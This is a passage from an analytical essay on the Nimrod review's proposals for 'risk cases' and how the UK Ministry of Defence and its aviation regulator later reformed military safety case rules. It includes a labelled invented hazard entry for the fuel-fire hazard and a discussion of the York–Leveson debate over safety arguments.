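In Recommendation 22.5, Haddon-Cave told the ministry to rewrite its rules, starting with Business Procedure 1201, so that risk cases would be SHAPED. The principles come from paragraph 22.37 of the review. When he restated them in 2017, citing that paragraph, he listed the six terms without defining them, as Risktec does in its summary. Readers have to work out what the terms mean from the twelve shortcomings he complained about and from how people have since tried to apply the list. Haddon-Cave gave no tests either, so the checks below are only examples of what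 an auditor could do.

### Succinct and document-lite

"Succinct" refers to the length of what a person has to read, and "document-lite" refers to how much paper the whole process generates. A two-page summary backed by forty volumes is succinct but not document-lite.

A succinct risk case would avoid the "bureaucratic length" that Haddon-Cave complained of. In slides on good practice, TÜV Rheinland (2018) observed that companies, particularly in the Middle East, commonly put as much information as possible into a safety case, which made the important parts hard to find. Some of the best safety cases contained relatively little and referred to detailed reports, which the company made available when needed. An auditor could test a risk case by lending it to an officer for twenty minutes, taking it away, and asking which three hazards were most likely to destroy the aircraft.

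A page limit would be easier to set, but authors can get round it by moving most of the text into annexes or replacing phrases with acronyms. Haddon-Cave seems to have been aware of such practices. The MAA External Audit Panel lists, among his further recommendations, one against the excessive use of acronyms and another against "prolix and repetitive reports".

Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to be "document-lite" because he feared that people treated a safety case as "some sort of paper 'vault'", in the words that Risktec quotes, where they could deposit risks and forget about them. He liked a remark that Commodore Andrew McFarlane, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, had made to his inquiry: "Safety is delivered by people, not paper." An auditor could check this principle by finding out who last used each document to make a decision. Any that nobody had used would be candidates for removal,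 although some evidence has to stay on file in case somebody challenges it.

An organisation could comply in form by scanning everything into a database. Tim Kelly had warned against this in an article that Haddon-Cave recommended to the nuclear engineers. Kelly thought people should take no more comfort from word-processor files or web pages than from paper. He wrote that "the biggest bear-trap" is believing that the goal is to produce a document, when it should be to produce a compelling safety argument.

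### Home-grown

Recommendations 22.3 and 22.4 already cover most of what "home-grown" means. The principle responds to the complaint about consultants who had never seen the aircraft. TÜV Rheinland reported that the vast majority of companies still paid a consultant to write the document, and said the company's own contributors should be people "at the right level, not just managers".

An auditor could ask who wrote the entry for each of the ten worst hazards, and when that person had last worked on the aircraft. The auditor could also take the duct entry into the hangar and ask a mechanic whether it matched the ducts there.

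The "home-grown" principle is probably the easiest of the six to fake. A consultant can draft the risk case, and it officially becomes the RAF's own once an officer puts the squadron's badge on the cover and signs it. Or office staff at the ministry can write it themselves, as the IPT did with its hazard ratings, without anyone from the flight line seeing it.

Even if the RAF really wrote the risk case itself, it would still need the manufacturer's engineers for some technical knowledge. A mechanic knows that insulation has come off a duct but probably doesn't know at what temperature a fuel seal starts to relax.

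### Accessible and easy to understand

A risk case is accessible if the people who need it can get hold of it, and easy to understand if they can follow it. The Military Aviation Authority quotes Haddon-Cave's phrase "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper", whose two adjectives describe failures to meet these two principles.

One way to test access is to time how long a mechanic on a night shift takes to find the entry for the compartment they are about to open. Emailing everyone a link to the file on an internal website would technically satisfy the principle, but a front-line worker may need something different from the full text. Forbes reports in *Safety Case on a Page* that staff at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment developed simplified summaries to make front-line operators more aware of the significant hazards and controls in their own workplace, and that facility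 teams asked for more.

A crew member could understand the entry well enough to explain, without looking at it, what would have to go wrong for the aircraft to catch fire. Diagrams don't necessarily help. Haddon-Cave told his 2017 audience that he had seen GSN charts yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". Kelly thought that coloured, hyperlinked charts could dazzle both their makers and their readers, and that nobody could judge an argument by counting the boxes in its chart.

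Plain words can mislead just as badly. Everybody understands "Tolerable", and a traffic-light chart showing H73 in green would have been even easier to understand, but a pilot who glanced at it would have known less about the aircraft than before. The language has to be simple enough to follow and still include the reason for the rating and any doubt about it.

### Proportionate

In a proportionate risk case, the effort matches the danger. This addresses Haddon-Cave's complaints about excessive cost and the space authors gave to trivial hazards. John McDermid and Tim Kelly similarly thought that the most significant risks should get priority and that the work should focus on decisions about accepting or reducing risk. An auditor could rank the hazards by the harm they might do and compare that ranking with the hours engineers spent on each.

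Proportionality can be circular. A team has to analyse a hazard to find out how dangerous it is, but it decides how much analysis to do by how dangerous the hazard seems. Once somebody had graded an explosion in the Nimrod's dry bay "improbable", further work on it looked excessive. The IPT may have graded the hazard low by mistake, but a team short of money can do so deliberately to justify giving a hazard little attention. A partial remedy is to base the amount of analysis on severity alone until someone has produced evidence about likelihood.

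### Where the principles conflict

A succinct risk case can't contain all the evidence, so it usually states the claim briefly and refers the reader to the support, which the reader then has to look up. One of Kelly's traps, which he called "The Approximation to the Truth", is a safety case that claims in a single box that the team has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is much less tidy. The Nimrod's safety case, with 40% of its hazards open, could have had such a box. Shortening the text makes it more important that somebody checks the evidence, but an organisation that is also trying to be document-lite may keep less of it, so a sensible compromise is to cut the prose heavily and keep the evidence.

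The analysis itself may have to be long. The Ageing Aircraft Programmes Working Group (AAPWG) gives guidance on zonal hazard analysis, in which engineers examine the contents of an aircraft for dangers, compartment by compartment. It recommends analysing a whole aircraft in phases, starting with preparation, then identifying hazards and assessing their risk. This is a lot of work, but it is how engineers would notice that fuel couplings and a hot duct shared a bay, a finding that would fit into a paragraph.

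People who write a home-grown risk case bring their own blind spots to it. Crews and mechanics had lived with fuel leaks for decades, and SPE describes a prevailing belief in the military that the way to prevent fires was to eliminate ignition sources, which made leaks easier to tolerate. Kelly observed that a safety case needs one person with the skills to develop it and another with the skills to challenge its assumptions. None of the six principles provides for the second person, whose skills Kelly said were too often missing.

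The principles also do little to test whether a risk case is right. The IPT's rating of H73 was a single English word, chosen by the ministry's own staff, with hardly any paperwork. It was wrong, but it could have passed a careless SHAPED audit on length, authorship, clarity and bulk.

### A worked entry for fuel near the hot duct

An entry for this hazard needs a likelihood, and the first step in estimating it is to compare the safety case with the maintenance records. The safety case rated a leak from the fuel pipes "improbable". According to SPE, the recorded rate of fuel-system leaks rose from 0.5 per 1,000 flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, but nobody noticed because nobody analysed the trend.

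If "improbable" meant, for illustration, one leak in a million flying hours, and the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, the size of the gap would depend on whether the figure applied to a whole Nimrod or to one of its more than 400 couplings.

If the estimate applies to the whole aircraft, the fleet should have one leak in a century. At the rate recorded for 2000, it would have 35 a year, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 3,500. If the estimate applies to each coupling, 400 couplings would give one leak in 2,500 flying hours, or four a year across the fleet, and the estimate is too low by a factor of about nine. This second comparison treats every leak as a coupling leak, which exaggerates the rate for couplings. An analyst who omits a probability's unit can therefore leave readers unable to tell whether the estimate is wrong by a factor of nine or of several thousand.

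The leak rate in the dry bay matters most for the crew's safety. SPE puts nine couplings there, though it also mentions eight. If leaks are spread evenly over 400 couplings, those nine would together produce about one leak every 13,000 flying hours, or one every 15 months in the assumed fleet. Most such leaks would not start a fire, because the fuel also has to reach exposed hot metal. But assuming an even spread probably underestimates leaks in this bay, where the duct heated the seals. Refuelling also put the pipes under extra strain. Modelling first attempted after the accident suggested that pressure surges might have exceeded the couplings' design limit of 110 pounds per square inch.

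The records themselves probably missed many leaks. From November 2006, two months after the crash, crews had to report every leak from the fuel system, including residual fuel. Over the next two years they reported more than 300, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod Fuel Leaks*, a page by solicitors for the crew's families. That is about 150 a year, more than four times the 35 in the calculation. The aircraft may have become leakier, but much of the difference could be leaks that mechanics would previously have wiped up without reporting. This is a good reason to follow AAPWG's advice to draw on many sources for probabilities, including maintenance data, surveys of the aircraft's condition and even anecdotes.

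The entry below is an invented example of what someone might have written in early 2005, after the duct ruptured on XV227. It refers to a duty holder, the named officer personally accountable for the risk to life from operating an aircraft fleet. Haddon-Cave later recommended this post.

| Hazard H73 | Fuel fire in the starboard No. 7 Tank Dry Bay |
|---|---|
| What could happen | Fuel touches the hot cross-feed duct and ignites. The fire would probably destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard. |
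| Where the fuel comes from | A leaking coupling in the bay, or an overflow from the No. 1 tank during air-to-air refuelling that runs back along the fuselage and gets in through gaps. |
| When | At any time in flight. Crews use the duct throughout, including during refuelling. |
| How often | Coupling leak in this bay: about once in 13,000 flying hours, from fleet records, and probably more often. Overflow: unknown. |
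| Protection now | Insulation on the duct, with gaps and missing sections. No fire detector and no extinguisher. Nobody can reach the bay in flight. |
| Not yet known | Pressure in the fuel pipes during refuelling; condition of the seals in hot climates; where an overflow goes. |
| Rating | Catastrophic. Not shown to be ALARP. Open. |
| Action this week | Duty holder decides whether to stop refuelling in flight, or to keep the duct cold during and after it, until engineers close the gaps in the insulation. |
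| Action in three months | Inspect the duct on every aircraft. Trace an overflow. Cost a fire detector and a permanent change to the duct. |
| Written by | A flight engineer and a mechanic from Kinloss, with design data from BAE Systems. |
| Reopen if | A duct ruptures, fuel appears in the bay, or the refuelling procedure changes. |

The entry fits on about half a page, and its most useful lines are probably the ones stating what isn't known. It would need references to the leak records and inspection reports so that a sceptical reader could check the figures. It also benefits from hindsight, because a real author in 2005 would have had no reason to single out this bay without first doing the longer analysis.

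## The Ministry of Defence's answer: keep the name, adopt the principles

In December 2009, seven weeks after the review came out, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government would respond. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that he concentrated on the new regulator for military flying, the management of airworthiness and the ministry's relationship with industry. The ministry also answered the recommendations one by one. It accepted most of what Haddon-Cave had proposed for safety cases, at least in principle, but refused to rename them.

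### The argument for the old name

The 2012 annex by the MAA External Audit Panel gives the ministry's written reasons. The ministry argued that the term "safety case" was already widely used and well understood "across Defence and the civil sector", and that a new term could confuse people. It also expected to achieve Haddon-Cave's intent "without the name change". The panel lists only four recommendations that the ministry rejected, and two of them were changes of name. The other name change would have made the "Director General Change" in the ministry's equipment organisation the "Director General Stability".

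The worry about confusion was reasonable. The ministry requires safety cases for ships and other complex equipment as well as aircraft. If only aircraft had switched to risk cases, the people responsible for a helicopter and for the ship it landed on would have had to find out whether the two terms required different work. Contractors would have had a similar problem with their civil customers. British law already required safety cases from offshore operators, and the Military Aviation Authority traces the nuclear industry's use of them to a 1965 licensing regime.

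The claim that people understood the term well is harder to defend, because Haddon-Cave had just devoted a chapter of his report to evidence that many people in the ministry did not. Nor did everyone in the civil sector use the term in the same way. In commercial aviation, according to the Military Aviation Authority, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part of the work. This is good enough for airlines because they fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Military aircraft do many different and sometimes dangerous jobs, so the armed forces need one argument that covers the aircraft, its people and its surroundings together. An engineer who joined the ministry from an airline could easily have misunderstood what a "safety case" should contain.

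The ministry also departed from its decision in its answers to three of the other recommendations, where it wrote about "risk cases" as though it had accepted the name.

### From the 2009 response to the 2012 audit

For each recommendation, the panel set out the ministry's response, an update from the new regulator and the panel's own comment. The six recommendations from Haddon-Cave's chapter on safety cases fared as follows.

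| Recommendation | Ministry, 2009 | Regulator, 2012 | Auditors, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1 Keep safety cases, but make them in-house, slimmer and consistent | Agreed in principle; duty holders to own them in service | Audits them throughout an aircraft's service | Did not examine slimming down or consistency in detail |
| 22.2 Rename them "risk cases" | Rejected | No update | No comment |
| 22.3 Stop outsourcing them to industry | Agreed in principle; industry still to supply the initial design safety case | Rules set the requirements and ownership | "Regulation completed" |
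| 22.4 Give crews and mechanics a major role | Agreed that they should have "a role" | Duty holders must involve operators | Involvement increasing but "still an evolving area" |
| 22.5 Rewrite the rules to match | Gave this priority | Published principles and instructions; people may take time to adjust | Agreed on both points |
| 22.6 Adopt the new definition | Accepted for aircraft, under the old name | Defence Standard 00-56 will include it at the next reissue | "Included as part of the regulations" |

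The ministry "agreed in principle" but made two substantial changes. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own the cases, but the ministry gave them to the duty holders, the officers accountable for the flying. The regulator would check the first version of each case and keep auditing the case while the aircraft was in service. This improved on the original proposal because the regulator would not be auditing its own paperwork.

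The other change let industry keep writing the initial design safety case. The manufacturer holds the design data, so it would have had to supply most of the contents anyway. The ministry said it would take over compiling the full safety case, combining the manufacturer's evidence with occurrence reports, records of faults in service and information on human factors. On the Nimrod, this would have put the fleet's leak records next to the claim that leaks were "improbable". But the change also means that the armed forces start with a contractor's document, as the Nimrod team did, and must be able to judge it.

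The auditors reported that keeping enough suitably qualified people remained a challenge and that the regulator had never been fully staffed. They did not establish whether the ministry's buyers had become an "intelligent customer", one able to judge what a contractor delivers.

The ministry also weakened Haddon-Cave's recommendation of a single risk register for all military aircraft. Instead, each duty holder would keep a register for the aircraft in their charge, using a common format and four-by-four grid for rating risks to life. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel found that consistency between the registers was still "work in progress", and noted that the equipment organisation might use other grids to match industry's. Senior officers could not yet rely on the ratings to compare aircraft types.

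The most important gap in the audit concerns the length of the safety cases. The panel stated that it "did not examine in detail" how far they had been slimmed down or made consistent. Two of the six SHAPED principles, succinct and document-lite, are about this, and it would have been the easiest part of the reform to measure. An auditor could have compared the page counts of ten safety cases from 2009 with those of their successors. The audit shows that the ministry had written new rules and given people new responsibilities, but it gives almost no information about the safety cases themselves.

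That is close to the audits of process that Haddon-Cave had complained about. In the panel's defence, it had dozens of recommendations to follow up and was open about what it had left out. The regulator had also issued the safety case instructions only in 2011, and a new rule for every military aircraft could hardly have changed many documents in a year.

### What the regulator found later

Auditors from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator, later reviewed the safety cases and were dissatisfied with them. The authority hired Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry, industry and universities, to investigate how the ministry could produce more effective ones. Niteworks delivered its final report in October 2016.

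The regulator's reasons for commissioning the study resemble a shorter version of Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings. Too often a safety case was "simply a repository for the Safety evidence", with "no coherent thread" to connect the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The equipment organisation's delivery teams, successors to the IPTs, often led the work, although the duty holders were supposed to own it. People had a poor understanding of what a safety case was for, especially when the ministry was buying something new. The current edition of the manual still includes these remarks, but they describe safety cases before the study and aren't evidence about safety cases today.

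The first set of rules had achieved little by 2016, when the regulator's instructions were five years old. Duty holders had the formal responsibility, as the ministry had promised, but the equipment teams were still doing much of the work. The connecting argument, which the old definition had always required, was often missing.

The name "safety case" had also become a problem. The Military Aviation Authority complained in *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), an article for the people it regulates, that they had applied the term "liberally, inconsistently and with a variety of prefixes", which it thought could lead to "confused, incoherent and ineffective safety management". The manual gives an example. Staff called the safety assessment of an aircraft's equipment the "Equipment Safety Case" and treated it as the safety case for the whole operation. For a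 Nimrod, that would have meant studying the pipes and valves without asking how often the crews refuelled in the air or when they ran the duct.

The ministry kept the old name to avoid confusion, but ten years later its regulator was blaming confusion partly on how people used that name. "Risk case" might not have done better, because staff could have attached prefixes to that too. Still, the familiar term had not given people a shared understanding, and the regulator had to impose one. It settled on "Air System Safety Case" and made its own regulation and manual the authority for the terminology. This modest renaming dealt with a different misunderstanding from the one that had concerned Haddon-Cave.

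### The rules of 2019

Niteworks recommended that the regulator require a safety case with an explicit argument, tied to a specific use of the aircraft and maintained throughout its life. The safety case would have to cover training, people, logistics and the ministry's other "lines of development" as well as equipment. The regulator accepted the recommendations. It published a rewritten Regulatory Article 1205, the rule that makes safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, and the first edition of the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* (Military Aviation Authority, *NAA 19/13*, 2019).

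In its 2019 article, the Military Aviation Authority called starting the safety case early one of the biggest changes. If engineers wait until the design is final, they can only make the best argument the available evidence allows. The regulator called the result the "apologetic Safety Case", of which the Nimrod's was an extreme example.

Under the current text, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, the process therefore starts while the aircraft is still a concept. The official in charge of buying the aircraft owns the safety case first, and hands it to the duty holder before anyone flies the aircraft in service. A safety case has only one owner at a time. This resolved a concern the auditors had raised in 2012, that ownership at the design and operating stages might need to be clearer.

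The article reflects several of the SHAPED principles, although it doesn't use the acronym. The safety case report should be one document in a "clear and concise format", and it should refer to evidence rather than copy it in, unless the argument depends on that evidence. The smallest categories of drone need no safety case, which is proportionate. In the manual, the regulator declines to provide a template that someone could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". This answers Haddon-Cave's complaint about safety cases that followed a mechanical format.

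It also requires independent assurance, which Haddon-Cave's six principles had left out. The checker must not be unduly influenced by commercial pressure, colleagues or rank. The regulator lets the owner of the safety case choose the checker, so a weak owner could still pick an undemanding one.

The article adopts "Home-grown" in a weaker form, saying that crews and mechanics should "influence" the aircraft's safety requirements and the description of how the armed forces will use it. An author could satisfy that with a couple of workshops. But the duty holder must also lead a formal review at least once a year and then issue a signed-off report and safety statement, which makes it harder for the owner not to know what the safety case contains.

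"Document-lite" probably fared worst of the SHAPED principles. A new aircraft that needs test flying goes through four kinds of report, covering strategy, purchase, test flights and service. After that the duty holder produces at least one a year and has to keep the old ones, so an aircraft with a career as long as the Nimrod's would accumulate more than thirty, even if each was short. The article is ten pages long, and the manual explaining it is 48.

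The rule is at its best on when to reopen a safety case. Besides the annual review, the article lists twelve events that should prompt one, and the Nimrod's history contains at least four of them:

- a design change, such as the extra air-conditioning unit or the permanent refuelling equipment
- a change in where or how the armed forces use the aircraft, such as the move to operations over Afghanistan
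- a change to the planned retirement date, which the ministry kept postponing
- a major incident or a serious airworthiness concern, such as the duct that ruptured on XV227 in 2004

The article's guidance also names air-to-air refuelling among the higher-risk activities that need their own explicit argument. An author following the current rules would therefore have had to write about refuelling when covering the Nimrod. That argument might still have been wrong, since the Nimrod team rated the duct hazard "Tolerable" even after the rupture on XV227.

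These rules have changed little since. The regulator withdrew the 2019 version of the article from 30 September 2022, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RI 2022/05* (2022), and replaced it with Issue 8. The manual's current version is Issue 3, from March 2023, which the Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 23/07* (2023) describes as a correction of formatting errors. The regulator's running list of amendments, the Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of authorised amendments (NAA) reference table* (2023), shows no later issue of either document up to the end of August 2026.

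### The definition that never arrived

In 2009 Haddon-Cave's new definition seemed more successful than his new name. The ministry accepted that a case is "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", provided that this applied to aircraft and that the term "safety case" stayed in use. In 2012 the regulator promised that the next issue of Defence Standard 00-56 would include this wording, and the auditors treated the matter as finished.

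The ministry has reissued the standard at least three times since then. A bulletin from the Ministry of Defence (2015) announced Issue 6, and Issue 7 followed in February 2017. The Military Aviation Authority's manual quotes the 2017 edition's definition, which is the same as before. The current edition is Issue 8, the ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). Nine months after it came out, the ministry updated its general guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which also quotes the standard's definition with the old wording.

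Regulatory Article 1205 also keeps almost the same wording. If the 2011 regulations included Haddon-Cave's sentence, as the auditors' comment implies, it was later removed. The ministry accepted his definition and reported progress on it, but went on using its existing one.

The standard may leave out the sentence partly because it sets requirements for contractors across defence. The ministry had accepted the sentence only for aircraft, and putting it in the standard would have changed the rules for submarines as well. That can't explain why the sentence is missing from Regulatory Article 1205, which covers only aircraft. The more likely reason there is that the regulator had come to a different view of what was going wrong. It writes in the article's guidance that the safety argument "has primacy", and complains that people often neglect it in favour of evidence. A regulator trying to get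 people to write down their reasoning would have had little reason to adopt a definition that let them leave it out.

Part of Haddon-Cave's idea survived. Under the article, the owner of an aircraft in service has to show that it is safe to operate, that people are operating it safely, and that every risk to life is both ALARP and tolerable. His test has therefore become part of what a safety case must establish, alongside tolerability. In its manual, the Military Aviation Authority credits him for the emphasis on hazards, but adds that managing them "does not deliver an argument in itself".

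### Were new rules the answer?

Some campaigners on military airworthiness dispute the need for any of this. They say the regulations in force before the accident were sound, but the ministry did not follow them.

Much of the Nimrod evidence supports the campaigners, since neither the IPT nor BAE Systems had followed its own procedures properly. A customer did not need a new principle to know that it should read a report before signing it off. Later events also fit the campaigners' view. If people had ignored good rules before 2006, one would expect them to ignore some of the new ones, and the regulator's later audits found equipment teams leading work that belonged to the duty holders.

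But a set of rules includes ways to detect when people break them, and those were not sound, because the ministry had let full airworthiness audits lapse. Creating a regulator with its own inspectors and making a named officer answerable for each fleet changed the rules too, and made the other rules harder to ignore. The later audits show some of this working, because the regulator found the faults itself, reported them publicly and rewrote its requirements without waiting for another aircraft fire.

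### The ministry's prediction

The regulator's audits suggest that by 2016 the ministry had not achieved what the renaming was meant to achieve. The 2019 rules are much closer to what Haddon-Cave wanted, but it is hard to tell how they have affected the safety cases themselves. The ministry now has one way to compare them, because the 2024 guidance requires project teams to use a "Safety Case Maturity Tool" to measure each report for a large system against a generic "ideal" safety case, and to send the results to a central dashboard. The tool is used to find gaps, so a team can presumably improve its result by adding material, and it's not obvious that cutting any would help.

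Refusing the new name probably did the ministry little harm. The faults that the regulator found were missing arguments, confused terminology and the wrong people in charge, and a new name would not have corrected any of them. Despite the reforms, though, the "safe anyway" assumption behind the Nimrod's safety case survives in a similar form in the ministry's 2024 guidance, which covers defence equipment in general. For old equipment that has no safety case, the guidance sensibly tells teams to consult accident records, defect records and anecdotal evidence. But it also tells them that "the majority, and most likely all, of the hazards" should already have been identified, with measures in place to control them.

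## Whether a case should argue that a system is safe or that its risks are managed

Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" because he thought that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to succeed whether or not it is safe. The ministry kept the old name because everyone already knew it, which did not address his concern. Safety engineers take the concern seriously but disagree about what to do. Tim Kelly and his colleagues at the University of York want authors to spell out their arguments, and blame bad practice for failures like the Nimrod's. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks that arguing for safety is itself partly to blame.

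### Starting from the answer

Someone who has to show that the Nimrod is safe will record that insulation covers the hot ducts, because this supports the case, but has little reason to look for gaps in it. In this way a safety case becomes what Haddon-Cave called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

He thought GSN could make the problem worse. The top box of a GSN chart contains the conclusion, so the author writes that first and then looks for things to put underneath it. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave advised nuclear engineers to make sure that "logic drives the answer, not vice-versa".

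He described such a chart as a "fault-tree analysis" meant to prove that something is fault-free. This seems to be a slip, because a fault tree instead starts with an accident and works down through whatever would have to happen to cause it. For XV230, the accident would be a fire in the dry bay. The next level would show two conditions that must both hold, fuel in the bay and a surface hot enough to ignite it. The level below would show possible sources of the fuel, such as a leaking coupling or an overflow from a tank. An engineer drawing this tree has to ask how fuel could get in, whereas an engineer drawing a GSN chart for the claim that the bay is safe from fire could cite the fire suppression system, which did not exist, without asking that question.

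Haddon-Cave's second warning, in a footnote to his review, was that some GSN charts covered an entire wall and that the notation "appears to have become an end in itself". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reprints the footnote in its guidance for inspectors. Kelly, who did much of the early work on GSN, shared some of this concern. Haddon-Cave quoted a paper in which Kelly and his York colleague Ibrahim Habli warned that a diagram of an argument can create "an illusion of truth".

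### The advice from York

Haddon-Cave took his alternative from Kelly and John McDermid, also of York. They pointed out that no system is absolutely safe, and that organisations normally put systems into service with limits on their use. A safety case should therefore argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should indicate where more work is needed.

This wording makes it easier to report bad news. A single uncontrolled hazard makes "the Nimrod is safe" false, so an author who has to reach that conclusion is under pressure to understate the hazard, perhaps by rating it "Tolerable". An author following the York advice could still produce a useful document, stating that the risks are controlled except for H73, the fire hazard from the cross-feed duct, and that crews should stop refuelling in flight until engineers have dealt with it.

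However, McDermid and Kelly wanted the safety case to *argue* this. Haddon-Cave's definition of a risk case includes a similar claim but not the argument.

The history of H73 also suggests that the new claim would not have been enough. The IPT rated the outstanding hazards one by one, which is very close to what Haddon-Cave wanted from a risk case, and it still called H73 "Tolerable". People can be as biased towards concluding that a risk is under control as they can towards concluding that an aircraft is safe.

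### Kelly's seven traps

In January 2008, almost two years before the review, Kelly set out his own view of what was going wrong with safety cases in a short article, "Are Safety Cases Working?", for the newsletter of the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association for safety engineers. Haddon-Cave thought it should be compulsory reading for many of the people then selling safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, summarises it at length. Kelly described seven traps, each of which has a parallel in the Nimrod's safety case or in military practice more widely.

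| Trap | What goes wrong | A parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The apologetic safety case | The author starts too late to change the design and can only excuse its faults | The Nimrod had flown for about thirty years before the work began |
| The document-centric view | People think the goal is to produce a document | QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read |
| The approximation to the truth | The author claims to have dealt with every hazard and refers the reader to a hazard log that is much less tidy | BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open |
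| The prescriptive safety case | The author follows a familiar structure, or piles up detail, without making a convincing argument | The work became a "tick-box" exercise |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the safety case again | Staff could get full access from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton |
| Imbalance of skills | Somebody can build the safety case but nobody can challenge it | QinetiQ's representatives asked no intelligent questions at the handover |
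| The illusion of pictures | Coloured, hyperlinked charts impress their makers and readers | Haddon-Cave saw outsized charts in military safety cases generally |

The ministry had helped to create the second trap, because its early rules for ships defined a safety case as "a comprehensive and structured set of documentation". A team that took this literally could meet the requirement just by producing documents. The manual suggests that the rules should have said people commonly *present* a safety case through documents.

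The fourth trap is less obvious than the others. Some authors show that the system complies with each clause of a safety standard, which can look thorough without explaining why this particular system is safe. Others reuse a structure that a regulator has accepted before. The manual advises organisations to worry when all the safety cases in a field start to look alike, because authors may be forcing each system's problems under the old headings and missing any that don't fit.

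In most of the traps, somebody has left out the argument or replaced it with something easier to produce, such as a bare assertion or a large amount of detail. Kelly therefore thought that people should write better arguments. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had found similar faults when it reviewed real safety cases. According to the manual, the poor ones contained assertions instead of reasoned argument, and assumptions that were unstated and unjustified.

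The apologetic safety case fits this defence less well. It does contain an explicit argument, and probably a skilful one. Kelly's example is "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". An engineer who argues well may be better at excusing a design that should be changed. Kelly's answer was to start the safety case early, but this could not help an aircraft already in service.

### What an author learns by writing the argument down

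A worked example in the manual shows why York cares so much about the argument. A team wants to claim that people are operating an aircraft safely, and supports this partly by claiming that all the aircrew are qualified. Anyone who looks for evidence of the second claim will find that it is false, because training units have to let unqualified people fly so that they can become qualified. The manual suggests claiming instead that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor. The team then needs evidence about its instructors, which it might never have thought to collect.

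Another branch of the same example includes the claim that the flying orders deal with the hazards. This claim depends on the team having identified all the credible hazards. The manual labels that as an assumption, which the author must justify elsewhere in the safety case. The Nimrod team made the same assumption without testing it, and missed the danger from the blow-off valve.

A signed confirmation that the crews are competent and the hazards are under control would have hidden both problems. This is the main reason the York engineers would object to a definition that does not mention an argument.

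The regulator has largely sided with York. In the model it developed with Niteworks, the main claim is still about safety. Risk management, compliance with the rules, and confidence in the processes that produced the evidence all support that claim. Risk management, which the manual calls the "overwhelming focus" of Haddon-Cave's recommendations, is therefore one of three supports.

The two claims need not conflict. Richard Hawkins, another York engineer, illustrates his method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* with an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. His main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", which he defines to mean that the risk from every hazard is ALARP. A reader who prefers Haddon-Cave's wording could substitute it without changing the argument.

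An older description of the safety case also combined the two ideas. Felix Redmill (2014) recalled on a mailing list for safety engineers that in the 1980s a safety case had to answer three questions: "What could [possibly] go wrong?", "Why won't it?" and "But what if it did?" The author had to begin with the hazards, as Haddon-Cave wanted, and then argue, as Kelly did. The third question would have been especially useful for the Nimrod, since the crew had no way to fight a fire in the dry bay.

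### Leveson's objection

Leveson (2011), probably the best-known critic of safety cases, limits the term to "an argument for why the system is safe" in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Hawkins summarises her criticisms as confirmation bias, assurance after the fact, and treating the safety case as paperwork. Assurance after the fact makes confirmation bias worse, because once a company has finished and paid for a system, everyone involved wants to hear that it is safe.

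Haddon-Cave made much the same complaints, but Leveson's point about bias also counts against his remedy. A project team that believes its aircraft is safe also believes that the risks are under control, and it will look for support for that belief too. Renaming the safety case a "risk case" does not give anyone a reason to look for contrary evidence. On this view, somebody needs the job of showing that the system is *unsafe*.

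Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. ONR's inspectors have seen what looks like the same bias in the nuclear industry, where safety case authors who fall back on expert judgment usually reach a "positive" answer that requires no further work or spending. Unbiased experts would presumably sometimes conclude that the plant needed improvement. ONR tells its inspectors that the adage should be "assume it's unsafe until proven safe".

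One argument for Kelly's position is that a belief that a system is safe is much easier to challenge when the reasons for it are written down. A contributor to the engineers' mailing list, in a message headed *Measurement + Control*, argued that explicit reasons therefore help to combat confirmation bias. The same writer admitted to seeing many safety cases written retrospectively, and thought that "But that's not proper use of safety cases" was becoming a weaker defence. This is a fair worry about Kelly's position, because a method is at least partly to blame if most people use it badly for decades.

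Much of the dispute comes from people using the same words differently. Andrew Rae (2014), then at York, went through the disagreements on the mailing list and found that most of the opinions could be reconciled. For instance, Leveson's view that strong prescriptive rules would reduce the effort reviewers need to make is compatible with Rae's view that every approach to safety needs strong review. The only real scientific disagreement Rae identified was whether an explicit argument increases confirmation bias and so makes good review harder.

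In the same exchange, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University listed six definitions of a safety case. The European standard for railway signalling requires only a documented demonstration that the product meets its safety requirements. A company could meet this requirement without arguing about risk, so evidence that such documents are useless would have little bearing on the kind of safety case Kelly recommends.

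Both sides of Rae's open question are plausible, perhaps because they concern different people. Writing an argument might help its author notice a gap, which would support Kelly. A reviewer reading the argument might follow one reasonable step after another until the conclusion seems inevitable, even if the author has left out something important. That would support Leveson, and both effects could occur with the same safety case.

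Some of the evidence against safety cases is also weaker than it first appears. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, which the US Chemical Safety Board has published, Wilkinson disputed a claim by Leveson that would have weakened the argument for safety cases in offshore oil and gas. He found no support for it in her paper and said that published data from the North Sea did not bear it out. Wilkinson also criticised her for giving too much space to the Nimrod. This criticism is reasonable, because a single disaster can show how a safety case fails but not how often such failures happen.

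### Defeaters and counter-cases

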